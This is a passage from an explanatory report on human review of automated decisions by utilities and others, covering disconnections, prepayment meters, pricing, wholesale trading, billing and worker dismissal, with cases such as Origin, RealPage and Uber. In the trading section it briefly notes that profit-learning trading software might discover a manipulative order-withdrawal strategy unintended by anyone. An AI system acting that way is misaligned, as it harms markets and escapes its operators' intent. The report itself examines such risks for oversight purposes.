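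More than 90,000 customers were affected in total, according to the Australian Energy Regulator (2022). The court ordered Origin to pay A$17 million, the largest penalty under the national retail energy law at the time. Of this, A$14.6 million was for the automated processes and A$2.4 million was for Origin's treatment of 18 customers. Origin told the court it was arranging to pay A$800 to each customer who had lost supply and to cancel their debts.

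Justice Mark Moshinsky found it "surprising and troubling" that software meant to help people in hardship had broken Origin's own hardship policies. Dissatisfied with the company's first explanation, he asked for more evidence. Origin's head of retail then said he had believed the system was lawful, but now thought the company had paid too little attention to its obligations. The judge called the case a reminder to ensure that automated processes comply with the law and company policy. A reviewer could have checked this before launch by comparing each automated step with the hardship policy. The design would have shown that the software set up new plans without asking what customers could pay.

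Complaints revealed the problem, but few of the people affected complained to an ombudsman. EWON, the energy and water ombudsman of New South Wales, and its South Australian counterpart raised 62 complaints with the regulator, fewer than one for every 1,400 customers affected. At that rate, a company that investigated only after 1% of customers had complained would have missed the fault.

The court also required human review for three years. Before disconnecting any customer who was in hardship or had reported difficulty paying, Origin's staff had to confirm that the customer knew about the hardship policy, that Origin had followed it for the past year, that the customer had been offered two plans and wasn't keeping to one, and that disconnection was a last resort. A compliance officer had to report to the board each year. These checks rely on records that the system may have created, so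 a clerk who only counts two plans in the file would repeat the original mistake. Origin said it no longer relied on plans from the faulty processes when considering disconnections.

### Forced prepayment meters in Britain

A prepayment meter supplies energy only while it has credit. A supplier that installs one in the home of a customer in arrears doesn't have to disconnect anyone formally, but a household that can't afford to top up still loses its supply. After the Ofgem settlement described below, the British charity Citizens Advice said that many of those affected had gone without heat in the middle of winter.

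British Gas installed prepayment meters without customers' consent between February 2018 and February 2023. Gaydio reported that agents broke into some vulnerable customers' homes to install them. The company suspended the practice after The Times exposed it, and Ofgem opened an investigation on 2 February 2023, according to its case page, *British Gas*. Ofgem found that the company already knew about inappropriate installations from an external review in 2018 and an internal audit in 2021.

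The case ended in May 2026 with a settlement in which British Gas agreed to pay £20 million into a redress fund and review the records of affected customers, according to DirectorsTalk's *Ofgem closes British Gas prepayment meter investigation*. AJ Bell's *Centrica's British Gas owes £20 million in redress after Ofgem probe* reports that eight suppliers paid a combined £73.6 million in compensation, debt relief and hardship payments after a separate review of installations in 2022 and 2023.

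The people who went to the homes could see things that no database contained, such as a cot in the hall or an oxygen cylinder by the bed, so this was not an AI failure. A visit protects a customer only if the visitor knows what to look for and can call off the job without being penalised. The company's records didn't protect anyone either. Two reviews had documented the problem, the first about five years before the practice stopped.

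A supplier can also switch a smart meter to prepayment remotely, without visiting the home. Ofgem's rules now treat a remote switch without consent much like a forced installation. Suppliers must try repeatedly to contact the customer, check on the household's welfare, and leave the highest-risk customers on ordinary meters. Ofgem's chief executive, Tim Jarvis, said that installation under a warrant should be a last resort, "with rigorous checks" (Ofgem, 2026).

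Ofgem has also examined whether suppliers carry out the checks. For its *Market Compliance Review prepayment meter installations* (2026), suppliers sent Ofgem weekly reports on forced installations and evidence from a sample of accounts. Ofgem examined system notes, attempts to contact the customer, and recordings of calls and visits. Recordings are much better evidence than a ticked box because an outsider can use them to judge whether the agent overlooked something obvious.

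### Finding customers who need protection

British energy companies keep a Priority Services Register of customers who need extra help, for instance because of age, illness or disability. In Ofgem's *OVO Energy* case, which concerned prepayment practices, the supplier agreed to pay £3.4 million to some of its highest-risk customers and those on the register. Customers who should have been on the register but weren't are harder to compensate, because the company may not know who they are.

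Companies often have the information but fail to record it. In December 2024, the Federal Court of Australia ordered Origin to pay a further A$12 million for breaches of its duties to people on life support equipment. Origin admitted more than 5,000 breaches, according to the Australian Energy Regulator. It had failed to register some customers after they or the network company had reported that somebody in the home needed the equipment, so no prediction was necessary to identify them. It had also failed to pass information to network companies.

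AI may help suppliers find vulnerable customers who have never told anyone about their situation, or who mentioned an illness only in passing. Ofgem and the Energy Ombudsman list identifying signs of vulnerability among AI's possible benefits. A language model could search call notes for words such as "dialysis" or "oxygen", and a predictive model could flag a home whose electricity use falls sharply in cold weather. Both will make mistakes, such as flagging a customer who mentioned oxygen for a fish tank or a family who are away on holiday.

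Suppose 10,000 customers are in arrears, and 500 of them have a serious medical need that isn't on record. A phone call costs £8 and always reveals the need. The company can call only the customers the model flags, lower the model's threshold so that it flags more, or call everyone.

| Whom the company calls | Calls | Medical needs found | Medical needs missed | Cost per additional need found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
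| Customers above a high threshold | 1,350 | 400 | 100 | £27 |
| Customers above a low threshold | 3,300 | 450 | 50 | £312 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 500 | 0 | £1,072 |

At the high threshold, 950 of the 1,350 calls are false alarms, but each false alarm costs £8 and a few minutes of a customer's time, while a missed need could end with a ventilator losing power. Preventing that is worth even £1,072. The company should therefore speak to every customer before disconnecting them, and use the model to decide whom to call first. The model is much more useful for customers who aren't facing disconnection, because calling a million of them would cost £8 million.

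The comparison changes if a flag does more than prompt a call. A false alarm might lead a supplier to pause debt collection, which lets the debt grow, or to record an illness the customer doesn't have. Some people will also resent a company guessing about their health from meter readings, and such a guess may fall under the stricter data protection rules for health information. A flag should therefore start a conversation with the customer, who should be able to correct the result.

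A missing flag is more dangerous. A customer who never phones leaves no call notes for the model to search, and someone whose breathing machine runs every night shows no sudden change in electricity use. If the disconnection software treats unflagged customers as not vulnerable, the model makes those customers less safe than when the company knew nothing about them.

### Who gets power back first

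Reconnection can be quick when a customer pays. Con Edison, which supplies New York City, cut off 27,881 households in October 2025, up from 6,780 a year earlier, and a spokesperson told S&P Global that nearly all had their power back within a week. After a storm, the company must choose which homes to reconnect first. This choice also affects continuity of supply, because homes lower on the list go without power for longer.

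Suppose a repair crew has two faults to fix. The first has cut off 900 homes and will take three hours. The second has cut off 40 homes and will take two hours, but two people there use ventilators with four-hour batteries.

| Order of repair | Total time without power, in household-hours | When the ventilator users get power back |
|---|---|---|
| Larger fault first | 900 × 3 + 40 × 5 = 2,900 | After 5 hours, an hour too late |
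| Smaller fault first | 40 × 2 + 900 × 5 = 4,580 | After 2 hours |

Software that minimises total time without power will schedule the larger fault for repair first. Programmers can add a rule that prioritises registered medical needs. A dispatcher might find a better solution, such as sending a van with spare batteries and repairing the larger fault first.

Outage data can be misleading. If 1,000 homes have lost power in each of two districts, but 200 people phone from one and 50 from the other, software that counts calls will rank the first district as four times worse. The second district may have made fewer calls because it has more elderly residents or a damaged phone mast. Smart meters that report a loss of power reduce this problem, but only where the company has installed them and the signal still gets through.

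When there isn't enough electricity and companies have to switch off areas in turn, they can decide the order in advance, check it against the register and keep hospitals on. During storm repairs, a dispatcher usually has time to approve the repair list and revise it every hour or so as crews report back. An appeal would do little for a household, since the power will probably return before anyone hears it. A phone line for urgent medical needs would help more, if the person who answers can move a home up the list.

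## Prices, tariffs and bills

A supplier that gives each of a million households its own electricity price for every half-hour sets 48 million prices a day. Reviewing each price for ten seconds would take about 19,000 people working seven-hour days. People therefore mostly review the rule that produces the prices rather than individual prices.

### Approving the rule

Reviewers approve the data a pricing model may use, set limits on its output, test it before release and watch the results afterwards. None of these steps is enough alone. For example, a 10% limit on monthly price increases would still let a customer's price more than triple in a year (1.10¹² ≈ 3.14), so the model also needs a ceiling on the price itself.

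Staff can test a new pricing model by running it on last year's customers and comparing its prices with the ones the company charged. If the average price falls by 1% but 5,000 households would pay 30% more, staff should find out what those households have in common. After release, staff still need to check individual prices when a customer complains or a bill is far outside the usual range.

The checks depend on how the company sets the price.

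| Setting | What a reviewer checks | What the company should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff approved by a regulator | The costs, the sales forecast and the reasons for charging groups differently | The data and calculations, so that the regulator can repeat them |
| Competitive retail offer | The inputs, the price limits and what different groups pay | Each version of the model, its tests and the offers it made |
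| Wholesale trading by algorithm | The trading limits, the tests and patterns in the orders | The strategies, limits, controls and test results |
| Individual bill | The meter reading or estimate, and the tariff | Every reading, estimate and correction, with the reason for each change |

### Tariffs that a regulator approves

A monopoly utility usually has to justify its prices to a regulator. In a common method, the regulator adds up the company's allowed costs and divides them by expected sales:

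price per unit = (E + D + T + r·B) / Q

Here E is running costs, D is depreciation, T is taxes, r is the allowed rate of return, B is the value of the company's assets and Q is the number of units it expects to sell. Suppose E is £300 million, D is £80 million, T is £20 million, r is 5% and B is £2 billion. The company may then collect £500 million. If it expects to sell 2,500 million units, the price is 20p a unit.

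AI can affect this price without setting it, such as by forecasting Q. If customers buy 5% more than the model predicted, the company collects £525 million, which is £25 million more than the regulator intended. Some regulators make companies return this surplus. Where they don't, the company profits from a low forecast, so a reviewer should check past forecasts for bias. If sales exceeded the forecast in nine of the last ten years, the model is probably biased, because an unbiased model would forecast too low that often only about 1% of the time, assuming the years are independent.

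Regulated utilities generally may not charge similar customers differently without a good reason, a practice known as undue discrimination. A factory connected directly to high-voltage lines can reasonably pay less per unit than a home, because it doesn't use the local low-voltage wires. Two similar homes on the same street should normally pay the same rate.

It is harder to judge whether a price difference is fair when a model sorts customers into groups by their pattern of use. The model might group homes with high evening demand, which do cost more to supply, but most of those homes might also have young children. The reviewer needs the cost figures for each group to decide whether the difference in cost justifies the difference in price. A regulator that can't repeat the company's calculation may reject the tariff or refuse to let the company recover the cost.

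### Retail offers and flexible prices

Where suppliers compete, customers can leave for a better price, so regulators often give companies more freedom over what they offer. But customers can compare only the offers they see. Ofgem mentions that AI could use detailed consumption data to switch a customer to another tariff automatically, and that the same data could reveal when people are at home. It suggests that companies tell customers the main factors behind AI-enabled decisions that materially affect them. A reviewer can test the explanation by changing one of the stated factors in a copy of the model and checking whether the price changes.

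Suppliers have a good argument for flexible prices, because electricity costs more to supply at some hours than others. Suppose a household uses 2,000 units a year to charge a car, and each unit costs the supplier 20p at six in the evening but 8p at two in the morning. Charging at two instead of six saves the supplier £240 a year. If the supplier passes on two thirds of that, the household saves £160 and the supplier keeps £80. When many households charge at night, the network company may also be able to postpone building new cables.

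Some households can't move their electricity use to the night. In a trial of 1,000 households, 800 might save £100 each while 200 pay £150 more. The average saving would be £50, but the 200 may be people who are at home all day because they are ill. A supplier can find them by using each household's meter readings to calculate its bill under both tariffs. It could then let them stay on the old tariff, or promise that nobody will pay more in the first year.

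This argument supports prices that vary by the hour, which can be the same for everybody and need no personal data. The case for prices that vary by person is different. Steptoe, a law firm, gives the example of a shop that sends a coupon to a customer who hasn't bought a product for months. If the coupon leads to an extra purchase, both the shop and the customer gain. The case for personal prices is weaker for household electricity, because a discount won't make most people heat their homes much more. A supplier that offers discounts only to customers who seem likely to leave mostly shifts costs onto those who stay.

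### Comparing what different groups pay

Removing income from a pricing model doesn't guarantee that it treats rich and poor customers alike, because another input may be closely related to income. Suppose a supplier charges 25p a unit to customers who pay by direct debit and 28p to those who pay by bill, plus a fixed charge of £120 a year for everyone. Collecting payment by bill costs the supplier an extra £24 per customer each year.

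Of the supplier's 100,000 customers, 40,000 have low incomes. They each use an average of 2,400 units a year, and 60% pay by bill. The other 60,000 each use an average of 3,000 units, and 20% pay by bill. For simplicity, assume that usage within each group doesn't vary with payment method.

| Pence per unit | Low-income customers | Other customers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price, including the fixed charge | 31.80 | 29.60 | 2.20 |
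| Part due to the fixed charge | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Part due to the extra cost of collecting by bill | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Remainder | 26.20 | 25.44 | 0.76 |

The 2.20p difference overstates the problem, because the fixed charge adds more to each unit when a household uses less, and collecting by bill costs more. With both accounted for, low-income customers still pay 0.76p more per unit, which is about £18 a year each, or roughly £730,000 for the whole group.

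The cause is the surcharge of 3p a unit. A household that uses 2,400 units is charged £72 a year for paying by bill, which costs the supplier £24. Two thirds of the customers who pay by bill have low incomes, compared with 40% of all customers, so payment method is partly a proxy for income. If the supplier cut the surcharge to 1p, the remaining difference would almost disappear. Nobody could have found the problem by checking one customer's price, because that price would have followed the rule.

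Such a comparison depends on what the supplier counts as a cost. If it counts expected losses from customers who don't pay, and uses the same model to predict those losses, the model's predictions will seem to justify the higher price. Reviewers should use measured costs where they can. They also need some information about customers' incomes, which suppliers often lack. A voluntary survey of a few thousand customers would help, although respondents may differ from other customers. Neighbourhood averages are easier to obtain but hide differences between neighbours.

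The company may find a difference and decide to keep it, for instance because the surcharge encourages people to use a cheaper payment method. A manager should then record the reason so that a regulator can judge it later.

### Laws on personalised prices

American lawmakers often use "surveillance pricing" to mean setting a person's price from data about them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, studied companies that sell pricing tools and published initial findings in January 2025. Its staff found that such tools could use details like a shopper's location and browsing history. The findings did not cover how much more people had paid, and they placed no new duties on utilities.

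New York passed the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act in 2025, and Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey followed with broader laws in 2026, according to *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, distinguishes laws about consumers' personal data from laws about competitors' data. California and Connecticut restrict some pricing tools that use competitors' data.

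Maryland's surveillance pricing law covers only food retailers and delivery companies (Venable's *Maryland Leads Wave of State Surveillance Pricing Regulation*, 2026). It bans them from using personal data to charge someone a higher price, but exempts loyalty schemes, promotions and price differences based on cost. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and companies get 45 days to correct a violation. It took effect on 1 October 2026 (Porzio, Bromberg & Newman's *States Take Aim at Algorithmic and Surveillance Pricing*, 2026). The headline of MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026) describes New Jersey's law as a ban for groceries. That law also put a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026).

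| Law | What it regulates | Does it reach utilities? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Disclosure when an algorithm uses personal data to set a price | Possibly, if an energy retailer sets individual prices |
| Maryland, 2026 | Personalised prices for food and food delivery | No |
| New Jersey, 2026 | Prices based on personal data | Unlikely, if it covers only groceries |
| Connecticut, 2026 | Prices based on personal data | Depends on its definitions and exemptions |
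| California and Connecticut | Some pricing tools that use competitors' data | Possibly in competitive markets, depending on the industries covered |

A monopoly utility that charges everyone in a class the same approved rate isn't setting personalised prices, so these laws matter more to competitive energy retailers. DLA Piper (2026) points out that Maryland's act uses "dynamic pricing" to mean personalised pricing, while New York's law refers to "personalized algorithmic pricing". Retailers could misread Maryland's term, because in the energy industry it usually means a price that changes with the time of day.

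The rules are still changing. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2026 and sent it to the governor, according to ICSC, a retail property association. The bill would ban prices based on personal data. It would also require companies whose automated pricing uses no personal data to disclose the kinds of input that affect the price, which could matter to suppliers with hourly tariffs. Colorado's governor vetoed a similar measure in June. In March, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome.

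### When competitors use the same software

Pricing software can also harm customers without using any data about them. Ofgem warns that companies may break competition law if they use AI to fix bids, prices or margins, or to exchange sensitive information with competitors. It expects companies to have an audit trail confirming that they tested the system for possible breaches, whether they bought it or built it. IT directors and managers can be personally responsible for a breach.

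The leading American litigation concerns apartment rents, not energy. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software, including AI Revenue Management, that recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued it in August 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) alleges that landlords gave RealPage confidential information daily, such as signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy, and that RealPage used it to train and run software that recommended rents to competing landlords.

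Rent-setting software that has data on competing buildings could keep rents high without any landlord contacting another. Suppose a landlord is thinking of cutting the rent on some empty apartments from $1,500 to $1,400. If the software has data showing that nearby buildings are almost full and that their tenants are renewing at $1,550, it may recommend waiting. The landlord earns more, and renters lose a discount that competition might have given them.

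RealPage's settlement sets different rules for training its software and for running it. Under the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), the company has to stop using competitors' confidential data to generate recommendations, with limited exceptions. It can train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from current leases.

Under the settlement, RealPage also may not discourage landlords from overriding the software's recommendations or reward landlords for accepting them. Landlords can have the software accept prices automatically, but only within limits they have set. If the software limits daily price changes, it has to allow decreases as large as the increases. Otherwise, the software could, for example, raise a rent by 5% in a day but lower it by only 1% a day, and undoing one day's increase would take five days.

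A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid the government no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Rico, 2025). In a separate class action by renters, a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling companies listed on the official website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*) are landlords and property managers, not RealPage, and they deny wrongdoing. The settlements ended these claims without a ruling on whether the pricing was illegal.

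None of these settlements binds a utility, but the federal competition law behind the government's case also applies outside housing. If several electricity retailers gave confidential prices to one software company, or several generators gave it their planned bids, they could face similar claims. A local network monopoly faces less of this risk because it has no competitor in its area.

The proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, suggests what a utility could ask of a software supplier. If Willow Bridge uses another company's pricing software, it must get certification that the product complies with the data restrictions, or accept a court-appointed monitor. Its compliance officer must run annual audits that include randomly chosen employees. The government can also inspect the code of Willow Bridge's own pricing software, a plain-language description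 of its steps, and documents explaining how the company trained it. A utility that wanted similar access to a supplier's product would need to write it into the purchase contract.

### Trading by algorithm

Utilities and generators also use software to buy and sell energy on wholesale markets, often too quickly for a person to approve each order. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1106* (2024) revised REMIT, the EU regulation against manipulating these markets, and added specific duties for algorithmic trading. Great Britain has its own version of REMIT, so the EU revision doesn't automatically apply there.

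Under the revised rules, trading is algorithmic if a computer automatically determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. Software that only passes orders to a market or processes completed trades doesn't count. The definition doesn't mention AI, so it also covers programs that follow fixed rules.

Article 5a requires a company that trades this way to:

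- set suitable trading limits and prevent erroneous orders;
- test and monitor its systems, and prepare for their failure;
- notify its national regulator and ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators;
- keep records for five years that are sufficient for the regulator to check compliance.

The regulator can ask for a description of the trading strategies, the limits, the main controls and the tests. Article 5a does not require a person to approve individual orders.

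A limit on bid prices can prevent an expensive mistake. Suppose a company wants to buy 500 megawatt-hours at €80 each, but a misplaced decimal point makes its software bid €800. The company could overpay by up to €360,000. A rule that blocks bids above €200 would stop the order before it reached the market.

Limits on single orders won't detect manipulation. An algorithm might place large offers to sell, withdraw them before anybody accepts, and buy after the apparent surplus has pushed the price down, without any order exceeding the limits. The revised regulation's definition of manipulation includes withdrawing orders in a way that gives misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A reviewer therefore has to look at how the algorithm's orders, cancellations and purchases fit together over time. This is especially important for software that learns from its profits, since it might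 discover such a strategy without anyone intending it.

The rules may still cover a company even if a person approves its orders. In an open letter about the duty to notify, ACER focused on whether an algorithm can set the details of an order with limited or no human intervention. A trader's involvement may still count as limited if they do little more than click.

### Estimated and corrected bills

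A correct tariff still produces a wrong bill if the meter reading is wrong. When a supplier has no reading, its software estimates one, usually from past use. Suppose it estimates that two similar households each use 300 units a month for six months, at 30p a unit. One household uses 200 units a month and pays £180 too much. The other uses 400 and later gets an unexpected bill for £180.

The average error for these two households is zero, so a report of average errors would make the estimates look excellent. Reviewers should also measure the size of errors regardless of direction, and how long each customer has gone without a real reading. After six estimates in a row, a meter reading would help a household more than a better model.

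Correcting an estimated bill can introduce another error. Suppose a new reading shows that a household used 600 more units than the supplier had charged for, and the price rose from 25p to 30p a unit halfway through the period. The household owes £180 if the software charges all 600 units at the new price, but £165 if it divides them equally between the two prices. The same £15 error on 50,000 bills would overcharge customers by £750,000. Half-hourly data from a smart meter can show when the household used the electricity. Without that data, the supplier needs a fair rule for dividing the units, and the bill should explain it.

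Before changing its billing software, a company can run the old and new versions on the same accounts. If 2,000 of a million bills differ and an intended correction explains 1,950 of them, staff have only 50 to investigate. They should also check a sample of the identical bills, since both versions may contain the same mistake.

Reviewing individual cases is practical for bills, as long as software selects the unusual ones. A company might hold any bill for more than twice a customer's usual use until somebody has checked the reading. If a customer normally uses 300 units a month, this would catch the typing error that added 630 units in the disconnection example. It wouldn't catch an error of 30 units, and it would be unreliable for a new tenant whose "usual" use is actually the previous occupant's.

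A clerk who corrects a meter reading should add a new entry instead of replacing the old one. If the record contains only the corrected figure, nobody can later tell whether the meter, the customer or the estimating software caused the mistake, or find other customers with the same problem.

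## Hiring, scheduling, discipline and dismissal

A utility with 3,000 employees might dismiss 40 of them in a year, so someone could spend a whole day reviewing each case. If the same company receives 5,000 applications for 50 apprenticeships, a recruiter who spends six minutes on each would need 71 working days. The company can have people review every dismissal, but for applications, as for prices, it has to rely much more on testing the software.

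### Where advice becomes a decision

MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) summarises the OECD's definition of algorithmic management as software, with or without AI, that fully or partly automates a manager's tasks, such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work. Companies often introduce such software to advise managers, and the advice later becomes the decision without anyone having planned it. The examples in the table are invented.

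| Use | What the software produces | When it becomes a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Screening applicants | A score for each application | Recruiters open only the top 200 |
| Assigning field crews | A proposed list of jobs and shifts | The list goes straight to workers' phones |
| Scoring call-centre work | A mark for each recorded call | Payroll software turns the average mark into a bonus |
| Tracking vehicles | A map of routes, speeds and stops | Three unexplained stops trigger a written warning |
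| Flagging misconduct | A list of employees with unusual records | The company blocks their logins before anyone has spoken to them |

The recruiters may think of the ranking as advice, but for the applicant in 201st place it was the decision.

A misconduct flag is weak evidence even when the software is fairly accurate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 field workers falsify their timesheets, and the software flags 90% of them along with 2% of the honest workers. It will flag nine people who cheated and about 20 who didn't. If the company disciplines everyone flagged, about two thirds of them will have done nothing wrong.

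### The Uber and Ola rulings

The leading European rulings on automated dismissal involve ride-hailing companies. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases against Uber and Ola. In one, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts for alleged fraud. In the others, drivers sought data that Uber and Ola held about them, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

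Uber argued that its staff had made the decisions, according to *Uber judgment* by the law firm BDK Advokati. The company said that software used dozens of rules to look for fraud, that two members of an operational risk team then decided what to do, and that its internal protocols required them to consider other facts that might confirm or rule out fraud. Such software may be ordinary automation rather than AI.

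Uber had already described the team's role to a lower court (EU Law Analysis, 2021). That court accepted Uber's argument, but the appeal court overturned that court's decision on this point. It found that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act" (quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court).

The appeal court held that the decisions about three of the four drivers were solely automated and broke Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber hadn't explained how its staff influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases where the team had talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver beforehand, which was enough to make real human involvement plausible.

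The ruling depended on what Uber could prove. Its staff may have studied every file carefully, but even a company whose managers investigate thoroughly can lose if it has no evidence of what they did. An interview isn't conclusive either, because a manager can hold one after deciding, but it at least gives the worker a chance to mention something the software missed.

The court also ordered the companies to disclose a great deal:

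- Uber had to give drivers the personal data behind its decisions to close their accounts, so that they could check whether it was accurate and lawfully used.
- Ola had to explain how it used earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" in allocating work and fares, according to TaxiPoint.
- Drivers were entitled to see the profiles and performance tags that the companies kept on them.
- In the data-access case, Uber had one month to comply. The information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand a decision or challenge it, as WageIndicator reports.

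Both companies had said that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and Uber added that it could help people evade its fraud checks. This is a reasonable worry, but the court found it didn't justify withholding all explanation. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

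A larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It found that Uber had, without human involvement, temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings (CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026)). Uber said that suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to Reuters text published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The company plans to appeal. If the decision stands, even a temporary block can count as a significant decision when it stops somebody earning. A utility that suspends a contractor's login as soon as software flags possible fraud would face the same argument.

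The Amsterdam court also treated assigning rides and calculating fares as automated decisions. In a collective claim, WIE International now argues that Uber's automated pay-setting and ride allocation violate Article 22. The comparison with a utility is weaker when software assigns jobs to salaried line workers, who earn the same whichever pole they work on, and closer when it allocates overtime.

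### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, sets stricter rules for companies that organise work through apps. Much of it applies to decisions that software "supports" as well as those it takes, so a company can't escape these duties by adding a signature. Platforms must:

- have a human being take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a person's account or contract;
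- employ enough overseers with the training and authority to override the software, and protect them from dismissal or discipline for doing so;
- evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives;
- explain decisions on request, and give written reasons for the most serious ones no later than the day they take effect;
- answer a request for review in writing within two weeks.

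If a decision has infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. The protection for overseers is unusual, and it reduces the personal risk reviewers take when they overrule the software.

Four of the 27 member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) reports that about ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and some already had laws covering part of the directive. In Germany, the upper house of parliament was still asking the government for a draft bill shortly before the deadline, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026). A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so for now most platform workers in the EU have to rely on the GDPR and existing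 employment law.

The directive would not cover most utility employees even if every country had adopted it. A company is a "digital labour platform" only if it provides a service at least partly online and at the recipient's request, uses automated monitoring or decision systems, and organises individuals' paid work as an essential part of that service. A utility may use the same kind of software as Uber, but its customers are buying electricity or water. It is less clear whether the directive would cover a subsidiary that lets households book boiler repairs in an app and sends self-employed engineers.

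A control-room engineer or call-centre worker therefore has fewer specific rights concerning the software than a courier in Estonia. A utility can still follow the directive's rules voluntarily, and they are a good basis for a dismissal policy.

### Reviewing a dismissal

Suppose vehicle-tracking software reports that a line worker's van stood in a lay-by for 50 minutes on each of three days. The company suspects he was avoiding work and proposes to dismiss him. He says he was waiting for the control room to confirm that a power line was dead before he touched it.

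A reviewer who sees only the tracking report can't tell which explanation is right. The control room's call log would probably settle the matter, but the reviewer has to know it exists, and the worker can point to it. Adequate review therefore starts with the underlying evidence, here the location data and the call log, not just a label such as "three unexplained stops". The worker should see the same evidence and have time to answer before the company decides. A hearing afterwards is a poor substitute, because by then he has lost his income and his managers have a decision to defend.

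The reviewer must also be free to disagree. The manager who proposed the dismissal is a bad choice of reviewer, and so is anyone who reports to that manager. The reviewer needs the authority to stop the dismissal and the time to check the worker's account. If, over several years, a company has upheld every dismissal its software prompted, it should find out whether the cases were all strong or the reviewers were reluctant to object.

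Having to write reasons makes the reviewer connect the evidence to the result. "The system identified a pattern of non-compliance" would fit almost any case. A useful statement would give the dates, summarise the worker's explanation and say why the reviewer rejected it. If the reviewer can't explain the rejection, the company shouldn't dismiss the worker.

In urgent cases, such as when the company suspects an engineer of stealing copper from live equipment, it can take him off the work immediately and keep paying him while somebody investigates. This costs a few weeks' wages but makes a mistaken suspicion much less harmful.

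### Screening thousands of applicants

Applicants usually have less to lose than employees facing dismissal, and there are far more applicants. Reading all 5,000 applications in the earlier example would cost £24,000 in staff time at £48 an hour. A company might accept that for one group of apprentices, but reading 100,000 applications a year would cost £480,000, and the readers would probably become careless long before the end.

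Reviewing a sample of applications can show how well the software performs. Suppose it shortlists 200 of 5,000 applicants and rejects the other 4,800. Recruiters read 300 of the rejected applications, mixed with some from the shortlist and with the scores hidden. If 15 of the 300 are as strong as the shortlisted ones, about 5% of the rejections were errors, or about 240 good applicants. With a sample of this size, the true number could plausibly be from about 120 to 360.

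The company should then find out what those applicants have in common. Perhaps the software looks for a British electrical qualification and doesn't recognise the Polish equivalent. Correcting that would help every affected applicant, including those whose applications nobody read. The company should also compare how applicants of different sexes, ages and ethnic groups fare. New York City's law requires a bias audit of some hiring software.

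Testing doesn't give a rejected applicant a human decision, and some rejections will be significant enough for the legal safeguards on solely automated decisions to apply. Applicants therefore still need a way to ask a person to review the rejection.

### Mobley v. Workday and American state laws

Many employers buy their screening software, so it can be unclear who is responsible when it discriminates. The most important American case concerns Workday, which sells human resources software. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026)). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026)).

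Mobley wasn't applying to work at Workday, so he needs a legal theory that makes a supplier liable. American discrimination law covers employers' agents as well as employers. Mobley argues that employers who let Workday's software reject applicants have delegated part of hiring to Workday and made it their agent. In July 2024 the court allowed the case to continue on this theory, and in May 2025 it provisionally let other applicants aged 40 and over join his age discrimination claim.

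In June 2026 a federal judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Workday had also argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd" for a company based in California and suggested it could expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

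The agency theory has a practical advantage because a supplier can see results from hundreds of employers and may notice a bias that would be invisible in one utility's 5,000 applications. But employers choose the job requirements and often the settings, so a supplier could be held liable for choices it didn't make. An employer such as a utility also generally remains liable for discrimination even if its agent is liable too.

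Several states have added rules of their own.

| Rules | What employers must do | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| California's civil rights regulations | Avoid automated systems that discriminate unlawfully, and keep records about them for four years | In force since 1 October 2025 |
| California's privacy regulations | Give notice, explain decisions on request and sometimes allow people to opt out, when software replaces human decision-making | Employers that already use such software have until 1 January 2027 |
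| Illinois's Human Rights Act, as amended in 2024 | Tell people when AI is used in decisions such as hiring or discharge, and avoid discriminatory effects | In force since 1 January 2026 |
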